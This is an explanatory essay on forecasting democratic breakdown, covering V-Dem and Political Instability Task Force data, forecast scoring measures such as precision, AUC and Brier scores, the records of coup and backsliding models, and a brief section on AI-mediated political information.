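# Early warning of democratic breakdown, and how to monitor AI's part in it

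## What is democratic breakdown, and how is a forecast of it scored?

Democratic breakdown happens when a country stops meeting the minimum standard for a democracy, which is free and fair multiparty elections with enough freedom of speech and association to make the competition real. For decades, political scientists have tried to estimate in advance which countries are heading towards breakdown, usually along with related crises such as civil war. Much of this work draws on two datasets. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers with funding from the Central Intelligence Agency, compiled a list of crises around the world since 1955. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries on hundreds of attributes, largely from expert ratings. More recently, people have also begun learning about politics from AI systems, which raises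 the question of whether anyone could tell from measurements that these systems were adding to the strain on a democracy.

The events are rare. Forecasters usually count in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reports 141 episodes of serious instability in roughly 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9 percent. The events are also hard to reverse. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites research showing that, over the last thirty years, 90 percent of democracies that recovered from autocratic control went through another autocratic episode within five years. A warning therefore has to come early enough to act on, and it has to be selective, because no foreign ministry or aid agency can treat fifty countries as emergencies every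 year.

### Four different outcomes

A coup is the easiest kind of democratic breakdown to recognise. In September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and General Pinochet dissolved Congress. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* dates the regime change to that single month.

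Gradual decline under an elected leader has no such date. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) argued that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement", an elected government's piecemeal concentration of power in its own hands, had become more common. Hungary is the standard example. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, held power for sixteen years. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers 2026) describes how it used a two-thirds majority in parliament to build a system that would outlast its time in office. *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2018) still called it an open question whether Orbán's model would turn into authoritarianism. By the end of 2025, V-Dem classed the country as an autocracy. Orbán then lost an election in April 2026 and left office, which shows that a country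 can fall below the democratic minimum and still hold elections that the ruler can lose.

Civil war is also a different event from democratic breakdown. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019), the task force's coding manual, requires that each side mobilise at least 1,000 people and that the fighting kill at least 1,000 over its full course, with more than 100 deaths in at least one year. Sri Lanka's war between the government and Tamil separatists lasted from July 1983 to May 2009. The task force's entry for it includes mass killings but no change of regime.

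State collapse means that nobody governs effectively. Marshall and colleagues count a state as collapsed when its regime cannot provide essential services and security to at least half of its people and territory. Somalia met this threshold in January 1991, when Siad Barre's government fell, and the task force counts the collapse as lasting until a new central government formed in September 2012. Somalia had been a one-party state since 1969, so its collapse was not a democratic breakdown.

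Researchers often pool these outcomes, partly because many crises are hard to separate: about half of the 141 episodes that Goldstone and colleagues listed combined several types, either overlapping or in close succession. Separate models also often have too few cases to learn from. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) tried modelling each type on its own in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* and got poor results. But pooling is a problem for anyone concerned with democracy, because only 42 percent of the onsets in their data involved an adverse regime change, and a model could score fairly well mainly by spotting civil wars.

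Even "adverse regime change" is a broad label. The task force's main test is a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. The label also covers revolutions and collapses of central authority, so it includes both Chile in 1973 and Somalia in 1991. The three-year window can miss a decline spread over a decade.

### V-Dem's scales

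V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of elections and the freedoms of expression and association around them, along with checks on the executive by courts and legislature, civil liberties and the rule of law. Researchers use the same data to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without sufficient freedom or fairness. An electoral democracy meets the minimum standard, and a liberal democracy also has effective judicial and legislative constraints and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025.

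Democratic backsliding, or autocratization, is a substantial decline in the institutions that make a country democratic, whether or not democracy ends. V-Dem's researchers count a decline as substantial when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral part of the index add up to more than 0.1. An adverse regime transition is a fall of at least one step on the four-type scale, and it can happen without a democratic breakdown. For example, by V-Dem's classification, the United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025 but remained a democracy, and Bangladesh, which had already ceased to be a democracy, dropped from electoral to closed autocracy that year.

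Classifications near a boundary are also uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 13 of the 87 democracies so close to the line that they might be autocracies, and 8 autocracies so close that they might be democracies. For these countries, a small change in expert opinion can produce a "transition", even if the ratings aren't biased in one direction. The speed of a decline doesn't reliably show what kind of event it is either. According to the same report, countries in the current wave of decline have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did in 2025. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five of them through military coups and one, Tunisia, through its president's seizure of power.

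### Where and when

Structural conditions are slow-changing features of a country that indicate where risk is high. A common example is infant mortality, which Baillie and colleagues think probably reflects how far people's basic needs are met; they do not assume that it causes coups. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis at a particular moment. In Albania, by the task force's account, police repression and fraud marred the elections of May 1996, and the government was already performing badly. Then the pyramid schemes in which people had invested collapsed, and by the following March there was fighting and rioting in the capital and the southern half of the country. An analyst in 1996 could have seen that the regime was weak, but would have found it far harder to predict the month of the crisis.

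Annual country data mostly capture structural conditions, which limits how well a forecast can predict the timing of a crisis. If a country faces a 10 percent risk every year, the chance of at least one crisis over ten years is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the country belongs on any watchlist. But a forecaster who predicts no crisis every year will be right 90 percent of the time.

Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator tends to change before the event, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The classification depends on the event. For example, a coup coincides with democratic breakdown but may come before a civil war. Sometimes the event's definition determines the classification. Coders generally date a civil war from the year in which deaths pass 100, so passing that threshold cannot give advance notice of a war.

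V-Dem released its scores for 2025 in March 2026, so a deterioration in February 2025 would not have appeared in the published data until about thirteen months later. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset each year, and it backdates the start of an episode once the decline is large enough to count. An indicator can therefore seem to give early warning in the final historical data even though nobody could have seen it change at the time.

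### Scoring a forecast

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 country-years with 40 adverse regime transitions, the base rate, or the share of cases in which the event occurs, is 4 percent. That is roughly the base rate for the V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast*, a public forecast of such transitions over two years.

A forecaster who never issues a warning misses all 40 events but is right in the other 960 of the 1,000 cases, which is 96 percent accuracy.

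Suppose a model gives each country-year a probability of breakdown. The forecaster ranks the cases from riskiest to safest, warns about those at the top, and has to decide how far down the list the warnings should go.

| Warnings issued | Events caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 50 | 18 | 32 | 45% | 36% |
| 100 | 26 | 74 | 65% | 26% |
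| 200 | 34 | 166 | 85% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 100% | 4% |

Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster flagged in advance. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by an event. As the forecaster issues more warnings, recall rises and precision falls. With 100 warnings, the forecaster catches 26 events and is 91.2 percent accurate. Never warning would score higher, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here. Going from 100 warnings to 200 catches 8 more events but adds 92 false alarms, between 11 and 12 for each extra event. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed breakdown is compared with a needless alert, which can't be determined statistically.

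Some studies define accuracy differently. Goldstone and colleagues set their cut-off so that the share of stable cases wrongly flagged equalled the share of crises missed. Under this measure, a model cannot score well by never issuing a warning, but it can still produce many false alarms. If both error rates were 20 percent in the invented set, the forecaster would catch 32 events, miss 8 and raise 192 false alarms, six for every event caught.

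Other measures don't require choosing a cut-off. One is AUC-ROC, the chance that the model ranks a random case with an event above a random case without one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of uneventful cases that draw a warning. When events are rare, a model can have a high AUC-ROC even if most of its warnings are false. The model in the table has an AUC-ROC of about 0.87, if the events fall evenly between the rows, but 74 of its first 100 warnings are false. Those 74 false alarms are under 8 percent of the 960 uneventful country-years, so they lower the AUC-ROC only slightly, but they outnumber the 26 events caught almost three to one.

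AUC-PR summarises precision across all levels of recall, so false alarms lower the score. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.04 here, and the model in the table scores about 0.32. Baillie and colleagues preferred this measure because their events made up only 2.0 percent of cases. However, the score for guessing changes with the base rate, and the V-Dem Institute puts the yearly rate of adverse regime transitions at anywhere from 1.4 to 10 percent. A model can therefore score better in a turbulent period simply because events are more common, so an AUC-PR figure means little without the base rate.

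AUC-ROC and AUC-PR both depend only on the order of the cases. If someone doubled every probability in the example, neither score would change, although a government told that a country's risk is 50 percent might act quite differently from one told that it is 100 percent. The Brier score tests the probabilities themselves. For each case, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average over all cases, and lower is better:

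Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

Giving every country-year a 4 percent risk produces a Brier score of 0.0384. If the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies in each band of the table, it scores about 0.031, an improvement of roughly a fifth. Doubling those probabilities worsens the score to 0.040, the same as giving every country a risk of zero. All these scores are small because the events are rare, so 0.04 can look impressive to a reader who doesn't know the zero-risk baseline. A simpler check, which Baillie and colleagues used, is to sort the forecasts into ten groups by risk and compare the number of events predicted in each group with the number that occurred.

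These scores are most informative in an out-of-sample test, which covers cases the builders did not use to make the model. With a few dozen events and many candidate variables, it is easy to find a combination that fits the past by luck.

### What it means for AI to mediate political information

An AI-mediated information ecosystem is the set of channels through which people learn about politics from material that AI systems write, select or summarise. A voter may ask a chatbot what a party proposes on pensions and get an answer written on the spot. A search engine may place a machine-written summary above the articles it draws on, so that some readers never open them. Recommendation systems on social media and video sites choose which posts a person sees and in what order. Campaigns, governments or private individuals can use language models to produce posts and comments in bulk, often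 without telling readers that a machine wrote them.

Some of these channels are easier to study than others. Researchers can collect public posts, though they may struggle to tell which ones a machine wrote. A conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company that runs it, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Recommendation feeds also differ from one account to the next.

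"Mediated" does not imply harm. This ecosystem includes both a chatbot that gives a voter the correct address of a polling station and a network of fake accounts. AI could also enter a forecast as either a structural condition or a trigger. A slow shift of the public from newspapers to chatbots would be a structural condition, if it mattered at all, and annual surveys could track it. A forged recording of a candidate, released three days before a vote, would be a possible trigger, but a dataset with one row per country per year could not capture its timing.

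## How accurate have models of political instability been?

The best-known model of political instability, built by Goldstone and colleagues for the Political Instability Task Force, uses only four facts about a country. They reported that it could identify, two years ahead and with over 80 percent accuracy, which countries were heading for civil war, an adverse regime change or another serious crisis. They had expected to need many variables and complicated interactions, but extra variables didn't help, and neural networks, which can fit much more intricate patterns, did not do substantially better. The model performed relatively poorly when other researchers tested it on more recent years.

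### The four variables

Goldstone and colleagues worked backwards from crises, as medical researchers do with rare diseases. Of their 141 episodes, 117 had reliable data from two years before the onset. For each of these, they randomly picked three countries that had stayed stable around the same time in the same region, giving 351 controls. For a crisis that began in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, for example, they picked three sub-Saharan countries that had no instability from 1965 to 1971 and compared conditions in all four countries in 1967.

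Because of this matching, Africa having had more crises than Western Europe does not raise the model's measured accuracy. But the matched sample is easier to classify than the real world. Crises make up a quarter of its cases, compared with 1.9 percent of all country-years, and the seven-year rule removes hard cases such as countries that have just come out of a war.

Three of the variables are simple: infant mortality relative to the world average, whether at least four neighbouring states have major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. The fourth is regime type. The researchers built it from two components of the Polity scale: how a country chooses its chief executive, and how open and competitive political participation is. A partial democracy elects its chief executive competitively but falls short of a full democracy, because the voting is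 partly unfree or unfair, or because political participation is still restricted or poorly established. Some partial democracies also have factionalism, which means sharply polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs that pursue narrow interests. The researchers' examples are Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup.

They then fitted a conditional logistic regression, which compares each crisis with its own controls. The model adds up the contributions of the variables:

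log(odds of a crisis) = baseline for the matched group + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each coefficient b multiplies the odds by eᵇ, the odds ratio. For partial democracies with factionalism, b is 3.61, so their odds of a crisis are about 37 times those of full autocracies with the same values on the other variables.

| Variable | All instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157.0 |
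| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |
| Infant mortality, 75th against 25th percentile | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbouring states | 22.0 | 16.7 | 1.1* |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.6* |

The estimates for regime types are relative to full autocracies. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be 1, which would mean no difference. Odds differ from probabilities, so if a full autocracy had a 0.5 percent risk, multiplying its odds by 37 would give a risk of about 16 percent. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13.5 to 101 for the figure of 37, and from 21 to 1,164 for the figure of 157, which rests on only 49 onsets.

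On the same data, the model correctly classified 82 percent of onsets, compared with 71 percent using variables from an influential civil war model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which include income, population and mountainous terrain. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before each onset instead of two, their model's accuracy fell only to 75 percent. This suggests that the model mostly picks up lasting structural conditions.

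### How many warnings were false?

For their out-of-sample test, the researchers imagined an analyst who had the model in 1994. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the coefficients using only earlier data, then ranked countries by risk, using information from two years before. They left out countries with ongoing crises and those less than two years old. The results below are for flagging the riskiest fifth of countries.

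| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, a recall of 86 percent, and correctly left unflagged 81 percent of the country-years without an onset. Goldstone and colleagues emphasised these figures. But only 18 of the model's 251 flags were correct, a precision of 7 percent, or 13 false alarms for every onset flagged. The base rate was 1.7 percent, so a flag raised the estimated risk about fourfold.

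In a typical year the list contained about 25 countries, of which one or two went on to have a crisis. That makes it a good starting point for an agency deciding which countries its analysts should study more closely, especially as only 0.3 percent of the unflagged country-years preceded an onset, but a poor basis for imposing sanctions or evacuating staff. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings of crises that came later. From their matched samples, the researchers estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten.

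In the paper's matched samples, 87 percent of the cases in the riskiest tenth were followed by a crisis. In its test on all countries, the riskiest tenth contained 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 percent. The rates differ mainly because crises made up a quarter of the matched samples by design.

The test may also not have been fully independent. The researchers re-estimated the coefficients without using later data, but they had already chosen the four variables and the regime categories using data from 1955 to 2003, which covers most of the test decade. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to them, because they added those cases to their list later. The model put three of the four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to establish much.

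### Does factionalism just measure violence?

The model's most powerful variable had drawn an objection before the paper appeared. Earlier research had found that regimes in the middle of the Polity scale, often called anocracies, were especially prone to civil war. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, pointed out that Polity's coding rules describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and that extreme cases can include civil war itself. When he removed the affected components from the scale, the relationship disappeared. In his view, the earlier finding mostly reflected the unsurprising link between political violence and civil war.

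Goldstone and colleagues responded to the criticism that factionalism was only a stand-in for unrest by adding separate measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If the criticism was right, the effect of factionalism should have shrunk sharply, but the odds ratios and the model's accuracy did not change significantly. They concluded that the danger comes from a polarised relationship among political elites, combined with partly democratic institutions.

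The reply is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the added measures may miss some of the intimidation and low-level violence that Polity's coders noticed. A more direct check would be to recode factionalism without information about violence and see whether it still predicts crises.

The objection matters less to forecasters than to theorists, because existing violence can be a good warning of worse violence, provided coders record it before the outcome. It matters a lot to anyone who hopes to prevent a crisis by making politics less polarised, since the coefficient might reflect something other than polarisation.

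The odds ratio of 157 for adverse regime change is inflated because the risk for full autocracies is low partly by definition. As Baillie and colleagues note, the task force never counts a move towards democracy as adverse. Full autocracies are already so near the bottom of the Polity scale that they can hardly fall the six points that usually define an adverse regime change, though they can still qualify through a state collapse or a radical revolution. It is more informative to compare partial democracies with each other. Those with factionalism had about twelve times the odds of adverse regime change, and about six times the odds of instability in general, compared with those without it.

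### More recent years

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, retested the model on other periods and found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years. They found that the decline was not simply due to the Arab uprisings, which began in late 2010. The uprisings could have reduced the model's accuracy because they began mostly in autocracies, which it tends to rate as relatively safe.

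Part of the fall in accuracy may come from how the researchers built the model. When researchers try many variables and keep the combination that works best, some of its success will be luck that does not carry over to new data. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the model predicted best in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. That would happen if the decade was unusually easy to predict.

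They themselves conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, and two of their findings support this. First, the model's performance varied substantially across periods, whereas a model that was merely overfitted should do well throughout the decades it was built on. Second, they found similar problems in two models by other teams, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, and it would be a coincidence if all three teams had been lucky in the same way. These results show that the relationships shifted, but they don't identify the cause. Candidates include the end of the wave of new democracies that followed the Cold War, and the spread of mobile phones and social media, which Baillie and colleagues mention as a possible factor in the Arab uprisings.

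Simpler models have also had low precision. Baillie and colleagues kept regime type and infant mortality, added the number of years since the last crisis, and refitted their model each year on a moving window of recent data. Their one-year forecasts had an AUC-PR of 0.108 for 1975–1999 and 0.078 for 2000–2015. They were reassured that the later score lay within the expected range, but that range ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so even a score half as high as the earlier one would have fallen within it. The model also tended to predict too many crises among the riskiest countries. When they varied the length of the window, they found no demonstrated advantage in using more than about 17 years of data.

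### Forecasting coups and sudden changes of leader

Other forecasters predicted narrower outcomes and updated their predictions more often. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) predicted when a country's leader would lose or gain power outside its normal rules, through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. The data covered up to 168 countries month by month and contained 45 such events between March 2001 and March 2014. Military coups accounted for 35 percent of these events and mass protests for 38 percent.

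The forecasts combined seven models, each focused on a theme such as public discontent, internal conflict or the spread of unrest from neighbouring countries. To try to deal with timing, each model had two parts. The first estimated whether a country was at risk at all, using mainly slow-changing conditions such as wealth and regime type. The second estimated when an event might come, using monthly counts of protests and disputes extracted from news reports.

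Their report for April to September 2014 reached the task force on 8 May and ranked Thailand fourth. Two weeks later the Thai army seized power. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014), a post on the team's blog, presents this as a success. The report did give advance warning, but the forecasters had assigned a probability of only about 9 percent, and a reader objected that anyone who followed the news in *The Economist* could have listed the likely countries.

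Andreas Beger, one of the forecasters, answered that 9 percent was 50 times the base rate. That overstates the difference, because his base rate was for a single month and the forecast covered six. The average risk over six months was about 1 percent, so Thailand's was about nine times the average, which is still a strong signal. But we can't judge the list from one correct forecast without knowing what happened in the other countries near the top.

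The team's forecast for the first half of 2015 missed the crisis in Yemen. Houthi rebels took the capital in September 2014, and President Hadi resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The forecast ranked Yemen 33rd, well below India, which was fourth. Yemen had been third in the forecasts for mid-2014, and Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) examines why it fell. The team found that Yemen ranked high only if they used the older models, left out data from the 1990s and kept some suspicious values for the share of the population excluded from power. Software had estimated those values after the original dataset ended in 2010. The earlier forecast had seemed better, but it depended partly on an error in the data.

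According to the same post, the system's out-of-sample AUC-ROC was consistently in the high 0.8s, but the team said they were "just starting to scratch the surface" on precision. The probabilities for the seven countries they highlighted ranged from 3.0 to 5.8 percent. These add up to about 0.3 expected events, so by the model's estimates the most likely number of events among the seven was zero.

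By 2015 the team was issuing forecasts monthly, between five days and two weeks into each six-month window (Ward and Beger 2017, *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*). They also made annual forecasts of coups alone. For 2017, they ranked Burundi highest, at 12 percent, and expected about five attempts worldwide, though they thought this number was probably too high because coups had become rarer since 2001 (Ward and Beger 2017, *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*). In a retrospective test for 2016, their method ranked Turkey, where a coup attempt failed that July, 26th.

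*How are coups measured?*, from Predictive Heuristics, reports a longer test covering 2010 to 2019. Forecasts of any coup attempt had an AUC-ROC of 0.81 but an AUC-PR of only 0.047, against a base rate of 0.012. As with the task force's model, the forecasts help identify which countries are at risk, but most countries ranked near the top will not have a coup in a given year.

CoupCast, a separate system run by the nonprofit One Earth Future from 2016 to 2021, estimated the monthly risk of a coup against each national leader. It combined two machine-learning methods trained on about 600 past cases. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) used its data to argue that Africa was on the right path, with a 55.5 percent chance of at least one attempt in 2019, down from 69 percent the year before. The trend then reversed, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's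 *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025) lists nine coups in seven African countries from 2020 to 2023. CoupCast did better on individual countries. It anticipated upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, according to *Predicting Regime Change*, a summary of a *Washington Post* report. A system can still rank countries usefully after the overall level of risk has changed, which is one reason to check its probabilities as well as its rankings.

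### What became of these systems

Several of the systems have lost their funding or their data. One Earth Future's executive director came to doubt that CoupCast's predictions could meaningfully affect policy, and the organisation handed the project to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. The published estimates stop in August 2021. CoupCast's later team, led by the political scientist Jonathan Powell, planned to relaunch it in spring 2025.

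George Mason University hosted the task force's data and analysis until 2012, when Jack Goldstone left the group. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, lost its government funding in February 2020, after a task force consultant developed an algorithm to code Polity scores automatically. The Center has since withheld or delayed updates, partly because the government could use new hand-coded scores to check the automated ones. The downloadable Polity dataset ends in 2018.

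As a result, nobody can run the 2010 model in its original form on current public data. Baillie and colleagues pointed out that the discrimination variable has not been updated since 2009, and they left it out of their own models for that reason. But regime type, usually their most important predictor, comes from Polity and now has the same problem. An early-warning system depends on someone continuing to pay coders to update the data each year. Without those updates, a model can become unusable even if its statistical relationships still hold.

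### Was the United States close to civil war?

Barbara Walter, a political scientist who had served on the task force, brought its work to a much wider public in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022). She argued that the United States was closer to civil war than most Americans believed, and that it had acquired two features associated with civil war: a regime between democracy and autocracy, and politics organised around hostile factions.

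The Center for Systemic Peace's scores gave her argument some support. The Center recoded American political competition as factional in 2016, and it says that under the task force's model this change put the country at high risk of instability. In 2020 the American score fell to +5, just below the Center's +6 threshold for democracy. It returned to +8 for 2021, before the book came out.

However, a high-risk rating from this model still means a low probability of instability. In the 1995–2004 test, 7 percent of flagged country-years were followed by an onset two years later. Some of those onsets were regime changes with little or no violence, so the risk of civil war alone was even lower. The United States has not had a civil war since it was flagged, but this is little evidence for or against the model, since most flagged countries avoid one too.

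The United States also differs from the countries used to fit the model. Baillie and colleagues found no high-income factional democracies in their data and cautioned against predictions for that combination. Even within the model, the country's wealth should lower its odds of instability. A factional partial democracy at the 25th percentile of infant mortality has less than a sixth of the odds of instability of one at the 75th. Ward and Beger's forecasts for 2017, which covered only coups and used infant mortality and economic data, ranked the United States 103rd of 161 countries for coup risk.

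The model's estimates also depend heavily on a single coding decision. Recoding a country from full democracy to factional partial democracy multiplies its estimated odds of instability by about 14, even if nothing else about it changes. The coders may have been right about American politics in 2016, but their decision involved judgement, and Monty Marshall, who leads the Center, is also one of the model's creators.

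The Center judges later events in the United States much more severely than V-Dem does. It codes a successful "Presidential Coup" and an adverse regime change on 20 January 2025, and gives the country a score of 0, which it places at the cusp of autocracy. V-Dem classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025. The warning that the Center derived from the 2016 change therefore came true about nine years later by its own coding, but not by V-Dem's, under which the country declined sharply without a breakdown of democracy.

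## Can democratic backsliding be forecast?

The Political Instability Task Force's model grouped democratic decline with civil war and state collapse. V-Forecast, a project of the V-Dem Institute, predicts only adverse regime transitions. Morgan, Beger and Glynn noted in *Varieties of Forecasts* (2019) that before V-Forecast, no public system identified the countries most at risk of such a transition, despite the prominent examples of Hungary and Poland. In tests on past years, V-Forecast ranked countries by risk well. Forecasting the year of a decline, or the first decline of a long-established democracy, is much harder, and the United States is the clearest recent example of both problems.

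### How V-Forecast works

V-Forecast estimates the chance that a country will drop at least one step on V-Dem's four-type scale within the next two years. According to the V-Dem Institute, the researchers start with more than 400 variables for each country-year since 1970. They combine V-Dem's own ratings with income and population figures and other researchers' data on coups, armed conflict and ethnic groups' access to power. The dataset covers up to 169 countries and more than 7,000 country-years. The variables come from the year before the forecast begins, so data for 2016 produce the estimate for 2017–2018.

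Three models then estimate the risk separately. The first is a logistic regression, like the task force's, but with a safeguard against overfitting. At a base rate of 4 percent, 7,000 country-years contain only about 280 positive cases, so an ordinary regression with 400 variables would mostly fit noise. An "elastic net" handles this by choosing the coefficients b that minimise

prediction error + λ × [α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σb²]

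where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two sums. The first sum pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. The second shrinks the coefficients that remain.

The second model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a measure of judicial independence is below a certain value. Each tree learns from a random sample of the cases and picks the variable for each question from a random subset. The third model, a gradient-boosted forest, builds its trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

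V-Forecast's published risk is the simple average of its three models' estimates. If the models put a country's risk at 6, 12 and 15 percent, the forecast is 11 percent. The researchers found that averaging improved accuracy, but the models are complex, which makes it difficult to tell which variables are driving a forecast. An aid agency cannot tell from the number alone why a country's risk has risen.

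The V-Dem Institute's second tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, is more useful for that purpose. It uses 12 random-forest models to estimate the chance of a marked improvement or deterioration in six areas, including elections, associations and information. The areas come from a framework that the International Republican Institute developed with aid organisations, which wanted to know where their programmes could make a difference.

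### How accurate it has been

To test V-Forecast, the researchers trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009 and used conditions in 2010 to forecast 2011–2012. They repeatedly added another year of data, retrained the models, and forecast the next two years. In test forecasts for 2010–2019, the combined forecast had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 (guessing would score about 0.50) and an AUC-PR of 0.45 (guessing would score about 0.04).

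V-Forecast's AUC-PR is about eleven times the score for guessing. By the same rough comparison, Baillie and colleagues' model of political instability and Predictive Heuristics' forecasts of coup attempts each scored about four times as well as guessing. This doesn't prove that V-Forecast is a better model, because adverse regime transitions may be easier to predict than instability or coup attempts. A country just above a boundary needs only a small fall to cross it, and the models have access to the ratings that put it there. A country whose courts and media have been weakening for several years is also an obvious candidate for a transition. Some of V-Forecast's success probably comes from detecting declines already under way.

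The comparison with guessing may also be too favorable, because the 4 percent base rate is for the whole dataset and transitions may have been more common in the 2010s. If the base rate were 8 percent, for example, a score of 0.45 would be less than six times as good as guessing.

The test also gave the models better data than a forecaster would have had at the time. It used version 12 of V-Dem's dataset, which runs to 2021, so the "2010" scores include V-Dem's later corrections. The two-year windows also overlap, so a transition in 2012 counts in both the 2011–2012 and 2012–2013 forecasts, and the test contains fewer independent events than positive cases.

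Forecasts published before the event would be better evidence. The V-Dem Institute has an interactive map of such forecasts, which shows each country's estimated risk and whether a transition followed earlier forecasts. But its published accuracy scores stop at 2019, so they do not cover the forecasts for 2022–2023. Those were still the newest forecasts on the page in May 2026, and the Democratic Space Barometer's newest were for 2020–2021. Neither page has a notice that the work has ended, but neither provides a current warning.

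Even an accurate ranking doesn't show when transitions will happen. V-Dem's lowest yearly rate, 1.4 percent, would mean about two transitions among the 169 countries, and its highest, 10 percent, would mean about seventeen. The same countries could top the list in both kinds of year, and a government planning its budget would need to know which kind was coming.

### Monthly forecasts from local news

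V-Dem's annual scores combine a full year of events in each country. Machine Learning for Peace, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, built a monthly alternative to detect early signs of repression. Its *Civic Space Data & Forecasts* describes a collection of more than 120 million articles from nearly 350 domestic news outlets and 30 international and regional ones. Software classified the articles under human supervision, and the team used the results to track 20 types of event in 65 developing countries. The events include protests, arrests, censorship, defamation cases and purges of officials.

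The project's page gives no accuracy score for its forecasts of these events. The nearest evidence comes from *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025), which used the monthly data to predict when armed conflicts and severe US State Department travel warnings would start. It found that the data significantly improved both sets of forecasts. Censorship, declarations of martial law and earlier electoral activity were among the useful predictors.

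Soltani and colleagues also preserved the order of events in both training and testing. A common method, k-fold cross-validation, divides the data into several parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the rest. With data ordered in time, a model can then be tested on June after training on July, when some effects of June's events are already visible. They also warned against short test periods, because conflict onsets make up only about 1 percent of observations and a two-year test might contain none.

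Their results are a good reason to collect monthly data, but they do not show that the system can forecast democratic backsliding. Governments also issue travel warnings because of crime, disease and natural disasters, and an armed conflict can begin without any change of regime. News data can also mislead, because a government that frightens newspapers into silence may appear to have become less repressive. International outlets can report only some of what those newspapers leave out.

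The project lost its funding in February 2025, after the Trump administration cancelled the Defense Department's Minerva Research Initiative and dismantled the US Agency for International Development. Its final civic-space data and forecasts cover events through November 2024. A year after the funding loss, the university's research group launched three public dashboards based on local news, announced in PDRI-DevLab's *New Dashboards for a Rapidly Changing World* (2026). Users can follow, for example, how legal pressure on civil society changes before and after elections. The group describes the dashboards as infrastructure for early warning, but the announcement describes tools for tracking and comparing countries and mentions no new forecasts.

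### Did anyone forecast the American decline?

The United States' Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the country consistently scored 0.80 or higher until 2017 and has scored lower since. Nord and colleagues found that the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century, while the electoral parts of the index remained stable.

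Neither forecasting system could have warned about the United States. V-Forecast's last published forecast ran only to the end of 2023, and covering 2024–2025 would have required a new edition. Machine Learning for Peace covered only developing countries. The Center for Systemic Peace had judged the United States to be at high risk from 2016, but a warning that stays in force for nine years is little help in predicting when a decline will happen.

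Forecasters without a suitable model can start from the base rate for similar countries, which is extremely low for rich democracies. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. By that standard, the United States was very safe.

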